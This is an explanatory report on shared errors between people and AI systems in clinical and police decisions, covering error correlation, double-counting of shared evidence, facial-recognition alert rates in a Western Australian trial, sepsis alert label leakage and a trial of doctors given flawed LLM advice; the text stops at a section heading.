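# Shared Errors and Human Oversight When Clinicians and Police Decide with AI

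## How people and AI systems decide together and how their errors combine

In a human-AI decision partnership, an AI system gives an output on a case and a person makes or confirms the decision. In a hospital, for example, software marks a suspicious area on a scan and a doctor decides what it is. In policing, a camera system reports that a passer-by resembles a wanted person and an officer decides whether to approach. The person is there partly as a safeguard, with the training and authority to notice the software's mistakes. How well this works depends on how often the person and the software are wrong, and on whether they are wrong about the same cases, which accuracy figures don't show.

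### A head scan and a police van

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a typical clinical partnership in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. An AI tool analyses the CT scan of a patient who may be bleeding inside the skull, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the highlighted regions and the images, then decides under time pressure whether to intervene. Treatment is delayed if both the tool and the clinician miss a bleed, and the patient may undergo an unnecessary procedure if both detect one that isn't there.

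The police example comes from the Western Australia Police Force, which tested live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page, cameras on or near a marked police vehicle scanned the faces of passers-by. The software turned each face into a template of its features, compared it with the people on a watchlist, and alerted officers when the similarity score passed a threshold. The force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) requires both a trained operator and the "engagement officer" who would approach the person to confirm every alert before anyone acts on it. An alert alone is not grounds for arrest, and the force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) classes alerts as lines of enquiry.

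Doctors and officers can work with AI in different positions, and the position determines which errors they can catch. The clinician with the head scan is *deciding with advice*. She sees the whole case, with the AI output as one more piece of information, and can find a bleed that the tool missed. The officer by the van is *confirming an alert*. He examines only the people the software has flagged, so he can stop a wrong alert but is unlikely to notice a wanted man who walks past without triggering one. A radiologist who corrects a report drafted by an AI system is *judging second*. This radiologist has all the images but also a finished answer, and the job is to find fault with it. A senior radiologist who reviews last month's decisions is *auditing afterwards*. Her review usually comes too late for the patients concerned, but it can reveal patterns that don't show in a single case, such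 as a decline in the tool's accuracy.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish "real-time oversight", which means correcting single outputs before they do harm, from "systemic oversight", which means looking for patterns and may lead to retraining or redesigning the system. They add a third layer, in which compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. They argue that a person at any layer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it, so an organisation that assigns the responsibility without the control creates an illusion of oversight.

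### The four outcomes

When a person and an AI system judge the same case separately, both may be right, only the person may be wrong (a human-only error), only the system may be wrong (a model-only error), or both may be wrong (a shared error). The system's answer could help the person correct a human-only error. With a model-only error, the person may adopt a mistake she would not have made alone. With a shared error, neither answer is right, so choosing between them cannot correct the mistake.

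*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit for hospitals and illustrates these outcomes with invented numbers. In the example, a hospital takes 1,000 cases for which it has established the correct answers. Clinicians judge the cases unaided, and a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language, judges them from the same information.

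| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), or about 7 in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong in 15 of 1,000 cases, 2.1 times as many. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of shared errors is 0.9% to 2.5%, so even its lower end is above the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent.

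Error correlation is the degree to which the person and the system fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. The usual coefficient for two yes-or-no variables subtracts the expected share of joint errors from the observed share and divides by a term for how much each party's errors vary:

φ = (0.015 − 0.0071) / √(0.095 × 0.905 × 0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 0.10

The paper does not report this coefficient, but it follows from the four counts. A value of 0 would mean no association. The coefficient is only 0.10 because errors are rare and the 845 cases that both get right dominate the calculation. Yet the model is more than twice as likely to err when the clinician is wrong, which is when a second opinion would be worth most. It errs in 15 of those 95 cases (16%), compared with 60 of the 905 cases (6.6%) that the clinician gets right. A hospital that saw only the coefficient might well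 consider the association negligible and stop worrying about shared errors.

### Why people and machines fail on the same cases

Doctors and LLMs have different weaknesses, such as fatigue in doctors and invented references in LLMs, so each could plausibly catch errors the other misses. Amoei and colleagues agree but warn against assuming it, citing a precedent from software engineering. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through one million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that some inputs are harder than others, so even systems of different design fail on the same ones. A faint bleed on a blurred scan, for example, is hard for both doctors and AI systems to detect.

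Shared errors may also come from training, since an LLM that has learned from medical text written by people may have absorbed the habits of thought that lead doctors to make mistakes. Clinicians and LLMs both show anchoring, for instance, but the doctor may fixate on a first impression of the patient while the model reacts to the order of sentences in its instructions. As a result, they can fail on different patients.

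Little is known about how large the overlap is in practice. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and others of physicians and LLMs on 2,133 written case descriptions, in which the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. This is a reason to prefer a doctor to a second LLM as a check on the first, but it doesn't make the doctor's errors independent of the model's. Amoei and colleagues know of no published data giving the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed model on a hospital's own cases, so they invented their example.

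Measurements from other fields suggest that human and AI errors are positively correlated. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human and LLM predictions on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that people and LLMs tended to err in the same direction. Instructing the LLM to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

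Their paper also shows mathematically why this matters to someone who doesn't know how good the AI system is. Imagine a forecaster with her own estimate of some quantity and an AI estimate beside it. If she knew exactly how the two estimates relate to the truth, any new information in the AI estimate would help her. Usually she knows only that the AI estimate tracks the truth at least to some degree. Byun and Wilder prove that if the two errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can still shift her estimate by a small, cautious amount in response to whatever the AI adds, and her expected squared error is certain to fall. With positively correlated errors, that guarantee holds only if

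γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own estimate that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two errors that she cannot rule out, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI estimate and the truth that she is willing to assume. As γ rises, the AI has to be better, or she has to be worse, for the advice to be a safe bet. Byun and Wilder read this as a drift from complementing people towards replacing them. The proof concerns numerical estimates and average loss, so it carries over to a diagnosis or an arrest only by analogy.

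### What the person does with the advice

The four counts describe people and models working apart. Once the clinician sees the output, the result depends on which advice she follows. The arithmetic in this part is the author's own and uses only the counts from the 1,000-case example. It assumes that no one ever catches a shared error, and that the clinician leaves alone the 845 cases in which both are right. If she accepts a share *c* of the model's corrections and a share *e* of its errors, the number of wrong decisions is

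15 + 80 × (1 − c) + 60 × e

| What the clinician accepts | Own errors left | Model errors taken over | Shared errors | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 0 | 15 | 95 |
| Half of the corrections, half of the errors | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| Everything | 0 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 80% of the corrections, 20% of the errors | 16 | 12 | 15 | 43 |
| All corrections, no errors | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

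A clinician who accepts half of the model's corrections and half of its errors would do as well by tossing a coin whenever the model disagrees with her. She makes 85 wrong decisions, fewer than she would alone but more than the model would without her. The clinician who makes 43 has the same skill and the same software, but she can tell good advice from bad most of the time. The human check contributes this ability, which neither the clinician's accuracy nor the model's measures. Someone who accepts half of the corrections and 70% of the errors does worse with the model than without it, making 97 wrong decisions instead of 95.

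The 15 shared errors stay in every row. If both accuracies stay the same but the errors overlap far more, so that 60 are shared, 35 belong to the clinician alone and 15 to the model alone, the discerning clinician who accepts 80% of the corrections and 20% of the errors ends with 70 errors instead of 43. A buyer who compared the two models on accuracy would see no difference between them.

The assumption about shared errors is a little too pessimistic for some tasks. When a case has many possible answers, the doctor and the model can both be wrong and still disagree, which may prompt another test. For example, the doctor may suspect pneumonia and the model may suggest heart failure when the patient has a clot in the lung. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

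Automation bias means accepting an automated output without the scrutiny the case calls for. It raises *e* in the formula, because more model-only errors pass into the final decision. Under-reliance means ignoring or discounting a correct automated output. It lowers *c*, because more of the clinician's own errors go uncorrected. A remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, a hospital that tells its staff to distrust the software may reduce both the errors they copy and the corrections they accept. Gaube and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean intervening on wrong outputs while trusting sound ones. They treat it as the most demanding standard for oversight, above taking over when the system fails.

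Anchoring is the tendency to hold on to a first impression or piece of information and adjust too little afterwards. Unlike in automation bias, the anchor need not come from a machine, and a person can examine a case diligently and still end up too close to where she started. A clinician who sees the AI output first may drift towards it, whether it is right or wrong, so that *c* and *e* rise together. If she has already settled on her own diagnosis, both may fall.

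### What agreement is worth

When a clinician and an AI system reach the same conclusion, how much confidence their agreement should add depends on how correlated their errors are. If the 1,000 cases are treated as yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a bleed, the clinician and model agree in 860 of them (again the author's own arithmetic). They are right in 845 of those and wrong in 15, so an agreed answer is wrong 1.7% of the time. That is lower than the clinician's unaided error rate of 9.5%, but if their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.8%. Someone who assumes independence therefore underestimates the remaining risk by half. In the version with 60 shared errors, agreed answers are wrong 6.3% of the time, so the model's agreement adds rather little confidence.

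Those figures hold only if the clinician and the model judged separately. A clinician who accepts every answer agrees with the model in all 1,000 cases, including the 75 it gets wrong, so her signature adds no information. Amoei and colleagues advise reviewers against aiming for high agreement because it may reflect shared success or shared failure. A related problem arises when two judgments rest on the same evidence. Treating them as independent is called correlation neglect.

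If face recognition software picks out a lookalike and a police officer compares the same two photographs, the resemblance that misled the software may well mislead the officer too. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that human review can catch false alerts, but that this doesn't make it independent evidence. For independent evidence, the officer needs something the photographs don't contain, such as a name, a document or an alibi.

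### Base rates and the Western Australian trial

A base rate is the share of cases in which the target is present, such as bleeds among scanned patients or watchlisted people among passers-by. When it is very low, a system can be wrong about very few of the people it scans and still be wrong in a noticeable share of its alerts, because nearly all the people it scans can only trigger false alerts.

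In Western Australia the watchlist held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Over the five-month trial, the Western Australia Police Force scanned 1,380,882 faces and received 292 alerts, 9 of which it counts as incorrect. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the 9 errors divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.1%, or about one alert in 32. Similarly, in the force's three-month figures, reported in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, 8 wrong alerts were 0.0009% of 905,117 faces but 3.8% of 209 alerts. The difference between 3.8% and 3.1% means little because, with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the full trial runs from about 1.6% to 5.8%.

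Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The smaller is the chance that the system will wrongly pick out someone walking past the van, about one in 150,000. An officer with an alert on his screen needs the larger one, which is the chance that the person in front of him is the wrong one. The rate per face is useless to him because it also counts everyone who triggered no alert. Like Western Australia, London's Metropolitan Police published the smaller number. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the force gave its false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces.

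The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on the crowd, even if the software stays the same. At the Perth Royal Show, the force scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts, or one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 over the whole trial. Apparently a smaller share of the crowd there was on the watchlist. If wrong alerts occurred there at the trial's average rate per face, we would expect one or two of the 15 to be wrong, or about 10%. This is the report's own estimate, as the force's summary does not give the locations of the nine wrong alerts.

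Poor images and an older algorithm can make false alerts far more common. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police received 2,297 false alerts and 173 true ones, so 93% were wrong, according to ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League*. The force blamed poor images from other agencies, an old algorithm and its own inexperience. Officers who work with alerts like those will probably learn to dismiss them, which can lead to under-reliance. If 31 of 32 alerts are correct, officers will probably learn to trust them and to expect a match even when an alert is wrong. The Western Australian force seems aware of this risk, since it tells reviewers in its impact assessment to look for over-reliance and automation bias after each deployment.

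Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports police commissioner Col Blanch as saying that each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation with the person concerned and none to an arrest. If that is right, all nine errors got past the comparison of images and were caught only when an officer spoke to the person. The conversation could reveal the error because it brought in information that the software had never had, but by then the person had already been stopped.

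Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia also rejects the force's rate, and wants to judge the system by how many of the 122 arrests end in conviction. He says that if half did not, the error rate would be 50%. But the conviction rate doesn't measure how accurately the system identifies people. A court can acquit someone the system identified correctly, and a conviction depends on evidence about the offence, which camera vans don't collect. His objection to the denominator is still valid, but the share of alerts that were wrong addresses it better than the conviction rate does.

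Neither rate covers the people the system missed. The force's summary gives no figure for listed people who walked past the cameras without an alert, and an officer whose job is to confirm alerts cannot supply one.

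## When clinician and AI rely on the same evidence: X-rays and sepsis alerts

Doctors and AI systems often work from the same evidence, such as a single chest X-ray or one set of blood results. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion counts that evidence twice. This mistake, called correlation neglect, can change a patient's treatment even when the doctor and the AI have both read the X-ray correctly.

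### Counting one finding twice

Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, which makes the odds 1 to 9. A doctor X-rays one of these patients and sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, so the probability that this patient has the disease is now 4/13, or about 31%.

An AI system then flags the X-ray because of the same shadow. The doctor has learned nothing new, so the probability is still 31%. If she counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9, and gets 64%. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat this patient, when she should have ordered another test. The same mistake can also reassure her too much. A clear X-ray that divides the odds by 4 lowers the probability from 10% to 2.7%, but counting it twice lowers it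 to 0.7%, which may be enough for her to cancel a follow-up.

Most AI systems add some information of their own. Suppose this one also detects a faint texture that the doctor cannot see, which multiplies the odds by a further 1.5. The correct probability is then 40%. But the AI's score combines the shadow and the texture, for a total factor of 6. If the doctor multiplies her own factor of 4 by that 6, she counts the shadow twice and gets 73%. The AI is more useful than before, but her estimate is still about 33 percentage points too high.

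A second opinion deserves a lot of weight if it is independent of the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, but after two independent flags it is 83%. If the AI's flag just repeats the doctor's, the probability stays at 6.5%. The doctor sees two flags in both cases, so she has to know where the AI got its information to interpret them.

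### What the AI adds and what misuse costs

Amin and colleagues build a general model around this problem. They split the effect of AI advice into two parts:

benefit of the advice = value of what the AI adds − penalty for misusing it

The value is how much the AI's output would reduce the error of a perfect reasoner who already knew what the person knows. The penalty is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of the perfect reasoner's. When the penalty is larger than the value, the person would do better without the AI, however accurate it is.

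To work out the size of each part, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of small, equally reliable clues about some quantity, such as the severity of a patient's illness. The person and the AI each have some of the clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when everything in the AI's output is new to the person, to 1, when nothing is.

They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance and grows in proportion to the number of clues. Call the precision of general background knowledge τ₀, the person's τ_H and the AI's τ_A. The expected squared errors are then

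person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI, neglecting the overlap: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

In the last formula, 1/T is the error she would have if all the evidence were independent. The second term is the error that the overlap adds, and it is 0 when λ is 0.

In this example, a person has six clues, and τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, so each clue adds 1/6. Two thirds of the AI's clues overlap with hers. The table shows the results of the formulas for a weak, a medium and a strong AI system.

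| AI's clues (shared with the person) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, perfect use | Person with AI, double-counting | Lowest error in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.483 | 0.507 | Person alone |
| 6 (4) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.481 | Person with AI |
| 9 (6) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.449 | AI alone |

The weak AI's advice would reduce the person's error by 0.017 if she reasoned perfectly, but double-counting adds 0.024, so the advice slightly increases her error. The medium AI's advice reduces her error by more than double-counting increases it. With the strong AI, her error still falls from 0.500 to 0.449, but the AI would now do better without her.

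This sequence is the intermediate of three patterns that Amin and colleagues describe. It occurs when λ is between one half and a second limit, which is 0.75 in this example and moves closer to 1 as the person becomes more expert. When overlap is low, with λ below one half, even a weak AI helps. If only one of the three clues in the first row were shared, the person's error with the AI would be 0.453. The two together remain the best choice until the AI does better alone. When overlap is high, with λ above the second limit, the combination is never best. If the medium AI shared five of its six clues with the person, her error would be 0.519 with its help, compared with 0.500 for either of them alone. A hospital in that position should rely on the doctor until the AI becomes more accurate than she is, and then on the AI.

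Better software doesn't necessarily move a hospital from one pattern to another. Amin and colleagues show that if each new version draws more clues at random from the same sources, precision rises but the overlap stays about the same. The overlap changes when the AI gets a new kind of data or doctors start looking at different things. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, since greater accuracy on what doctors already know adds little.

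The model assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are, and that her only mistake is to ignore the overlap in their evidence completely. It also assumes that she never learns, whereas a real doctor might notice after a few hundred cases that the AI tends to agree with her when she is wrong. Amin and colleagues leave learning to future work and say that it could keep people useful for longer. They also conclude that, if people don't learn, the AI alone eventually performs best. That requires the AI's precision to keep rising, but in their model the AI can use only the clues it has access to. Where much of the evidence comes from talking to and examining the patient, it may run out of clues before it becomes precise enough. No one has yet measured λ in a hospital, so a radiology department cannot tell which of the three patterns applies to it.

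### Radiologists with AI probabilities

The main evidence that clinicians neglect the overlap comes from an experiment that used a 2019 algorithm and whose results first circulated in 2023. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the latest account. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the round, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. For each possible abnormality, they stated a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

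The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and assessed each case from the image alone. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every case and used their average opinion as the standard. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with the five radiologists. The main analysis covers two broad categories: lung opacities, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

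By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its probabilities and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The radiologists responded to the AI by moving their probabilities 18% closer to its own, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI never had, reduced their average error by 4%.

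On average, the gains and losses from the AI's advice cancelled out. The advice helped when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, but radiologists did worse with it when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed the performance of those who had been rightly confident that nothing was there. A perfect reasoner could never do worse on average with extra information, because she could ignore it, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's advice with their own judgment wrongly.

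To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI, in one group at least two weeks apart so that she would not remember the first reading. They described her final opinion as a weighted sum on the scale of log-odds, where multiplying odds becomes adding:

opinion with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × her own opinion without AI

A perfect reasoner would give both weights a value of 1 and count as "evidence from the AI" only what the AI adds to her own reading. The researchers compared this with a version in which the radiologist takes the AI's evidence at face value, as if it didn't come from the same X-ray she is reading. The second version fitted the data far better, with a misfit of 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for two versions that allowed for the overlap. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for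 the radiologist's own opinion.

In a hypothetical case, a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist puts the probability that her patient has it at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI as a separate source, she takes its answer as further evidence for the condition, because 30% is well above 10%. With the estimated weights, she raises her probability from 50% to 59%. But the AI examined the same X-ray and gave a lower probability than she did, so she should probably have lowered it. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists also gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although a perfect reasoner would on average have lowered hers.

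Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings the radiologist's way of reasoning led her in the wrong direction. In those readings, the AI increased her average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where she moved in the right direction without overshooting, her average error fell by 0.095.

The radiologists thus gave the AI too little weight, which is under-reliance, and also failed to allow for the shared evidence. The first mistake limits the damage from the second. If a training course persuaded the radiologist in the invented case to give the AI full weight, but taught her nothing about the overlap, her estimate would rise from 50% to 79%. A hospital that sees its radiologists discounting good software might well order such a course.

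This explanation is less certain than the main result. Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, but not the comparison between models of how radiologists reason. The comparison also assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything she took from the image that the AI might also have used. However, only the face-value model reproduced the harm done by uncertain AI predictions, which supports this explanation. The researchers also ruled out a simpler explanation, that radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's for fear of missing something. That rule could never lower an estimate, but radiologists lowered theirs when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong.

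Because the radiologists combined the sources so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. This resembles the high-overlap pattern in Amin and colleagues' model. But the result comes from radiologists who had seen 50 practice cases and had no chance to learn over months where the AI tends to fail.

### What later studies found

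About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment improved with the AI. In 2024 Yu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists improved. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found a better predictor, which was how well radiologists judged their own accuracy. Those who judged it well gained more from the AI. This makes sense, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to take the AI's advice. The finding suggests that a hospital could help by showing radiologists their own error rates, although no one has tested this on these data.

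*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in daily practice, over more than 100,000 scans, while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, but this fell to 12% by the second year. Some still dismissed half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

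So people do change with experience, unlike the person in the model by Amin and colleagues. It is harder to tell whether these radiologists improved. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have checked them less carefully, and either would increase their agreement with the AI. The follow-up scans are only weak evidence. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of later scans within 30 days that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots.

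### A sepsis model that echoes the doctor

In radiology, the doctor and the AI use the same image. With sepsis alerts, some of the AI's evidence may come from what the doctor does. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so many US hospitals run software that calculates each patient's risk from the electronic health record every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

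A patient's record also reflects what the doctor suspects. When she suspects sepsis, she orders a blood culture, a lactate test and perhaps antibiotics, and each order goes into the record. Because patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis, a model trained on past records raises the patient's score and sends an alert. The alert seems to confirm the doctor's suspicion, but her suspicion triggered it. If she treats the alert as new evidence, she counts her own suspicion twice, which is the mistake described at the start of this section. Researchers call the underlying flaw label leakage, because traces of the answer have leaked into the data that the model uses to predict it.

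Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic sells the electronic record system that many US hospitals use, and hundreds of them had adopted the model. Using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020 (4.9% involved sepsis), the researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a patient with sepsis has a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

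| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians had also ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the patients an alert could help most, and the model did no better than chance for them. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. The middle row shows the usual test of such a model, but it still includes many late predictions, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

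In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said her team suspects that some of the model's data reflect, perhaps unintentionally, the clinician's belief that the patient has sepsis. This may not explain the whole decline, since the record contains less information of any kind early in a hospital stay. Other evaluations of the first version also found it weak. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 in 2021, and Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

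### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. According to the company, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 patient visits. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when counting only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. For the cases the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

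This is a large improvement on 0.47, though the two studies defined sepsis differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable. The new model evidently does more than repeat the doctor's judgment, but it may still repeat it to some extent, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among the model's inputs.

An alert can also affect the data used to judge whether it was correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that it didn't happen often.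 Their definition also leaves out any patient whose sepsis nobody treated, so a case that both the doctor and the model missed would not be counted as an error.

On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the remaining cases, which at Michigan is only about 42% of the total.

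### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when staff receive so many unhelpful alerts that they stop paying attention. Over a whole hospital stay, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new model at the same threshold had sepsis. But a nurse has to decide about one alert at a time, and individual alerts are correct less often. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one that precedes sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, found a similar gap for the same model. About 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 4% of individual alerts were correct.

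Someone who dismissed every alert would therefore be right at least 95% of the time. Unlike the officers in the Western Australian trial, hospital staff learn to expect false alarms, and they may then dismiss a correct alert too. This kind of under-reliance can develop in anyone who notices how often the alerts are wrong, even if they have no prejudice against computers.

Even correct alerts can contribute to it. Kamran and colleagues point out that an alert about a patient the doctor is already treating takes up her time and gives her no new information. After a few of these, she learns that the alerts are either wrong or late. An accuracy study would count the late alerts as correct.

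Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts, for example by silencing further alerts about the same patient for eight hours. Wong and colleagues simulated this and found far fewer alerts, but the remaining ones were no more likely to be right. They suggest that a nurse at the bedside or a short team meeting should sort the true alerts from the false ones. A nurse who examines the patient can also add information that the record lacks. The study counted alerts but not the responses to them, so it does not show how many correct alerts clinicians ignored.

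Wong and colleagues did not set out to test whether alerts save lives. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that customers with other ways of handling the alerts had published good results for patients, even with the first version. Independent studies offer some support for sepsis alerts in general. In a randomised trial in an emergency department, published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues sent the warnings to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians, and patients received antibiotics sooner. Boussina and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer patients with sepsis died after the University of California San Diego introduced a different model, COMPOSER, in its emergency departments. They compared deaths before and after the introduction, so other changes in care may have contributed.

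## Doctors who receive wrong advice from a language model

The chest X-ray algorithm and the sepsis model each give a doctor a number, while an LLM gives a diagnosis with reasons, in fluent prose. The prose is usually just as fluent when the diagnosis is wrong. Doctors' reactions to such mistakes are hard to study in ordinary practice because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. Researchers have therefore planted errors in the advice to see whether doctors catch them.

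### The Lahore trial

Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a trial of this kind between June and August 2025 and published it in the journal NEJM AI in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

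Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). They could use their normal reference sources and could choose to open a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each vignette. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen physicians. The other 22 received error-free recommendations.

Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the results. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025) in the AEA RCT Registry, a doctor named three possible diagnoses for each vignette and earned a point for each plausible one. The findings she listed for and against a diagnosis earned one point if they were partly right and two if they were completely right. Her top diagnosis and suggested next steps earned points in a similar way. A doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis can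 lose points several times, because the findings and tests that go with it will often be wrong too.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the raw ones, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points, so the exact size of the effect depends somewhat on the statistical model. It is fairly certain that there was an effect, but 22 doctors in each group are too few to show reliably who is most at risk. Splitting each group by experience, for instance, would leave about 11 doctors in each half.

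The average also understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If the errors lowered performance only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases averaged about 28 points. Some doctors may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% never opened the advice, the loss on a flawed case among those who did would be closer to 40 points. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that many of the doctors who read a wrong recommendation followed it at least partly.

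### What the 14 points compare

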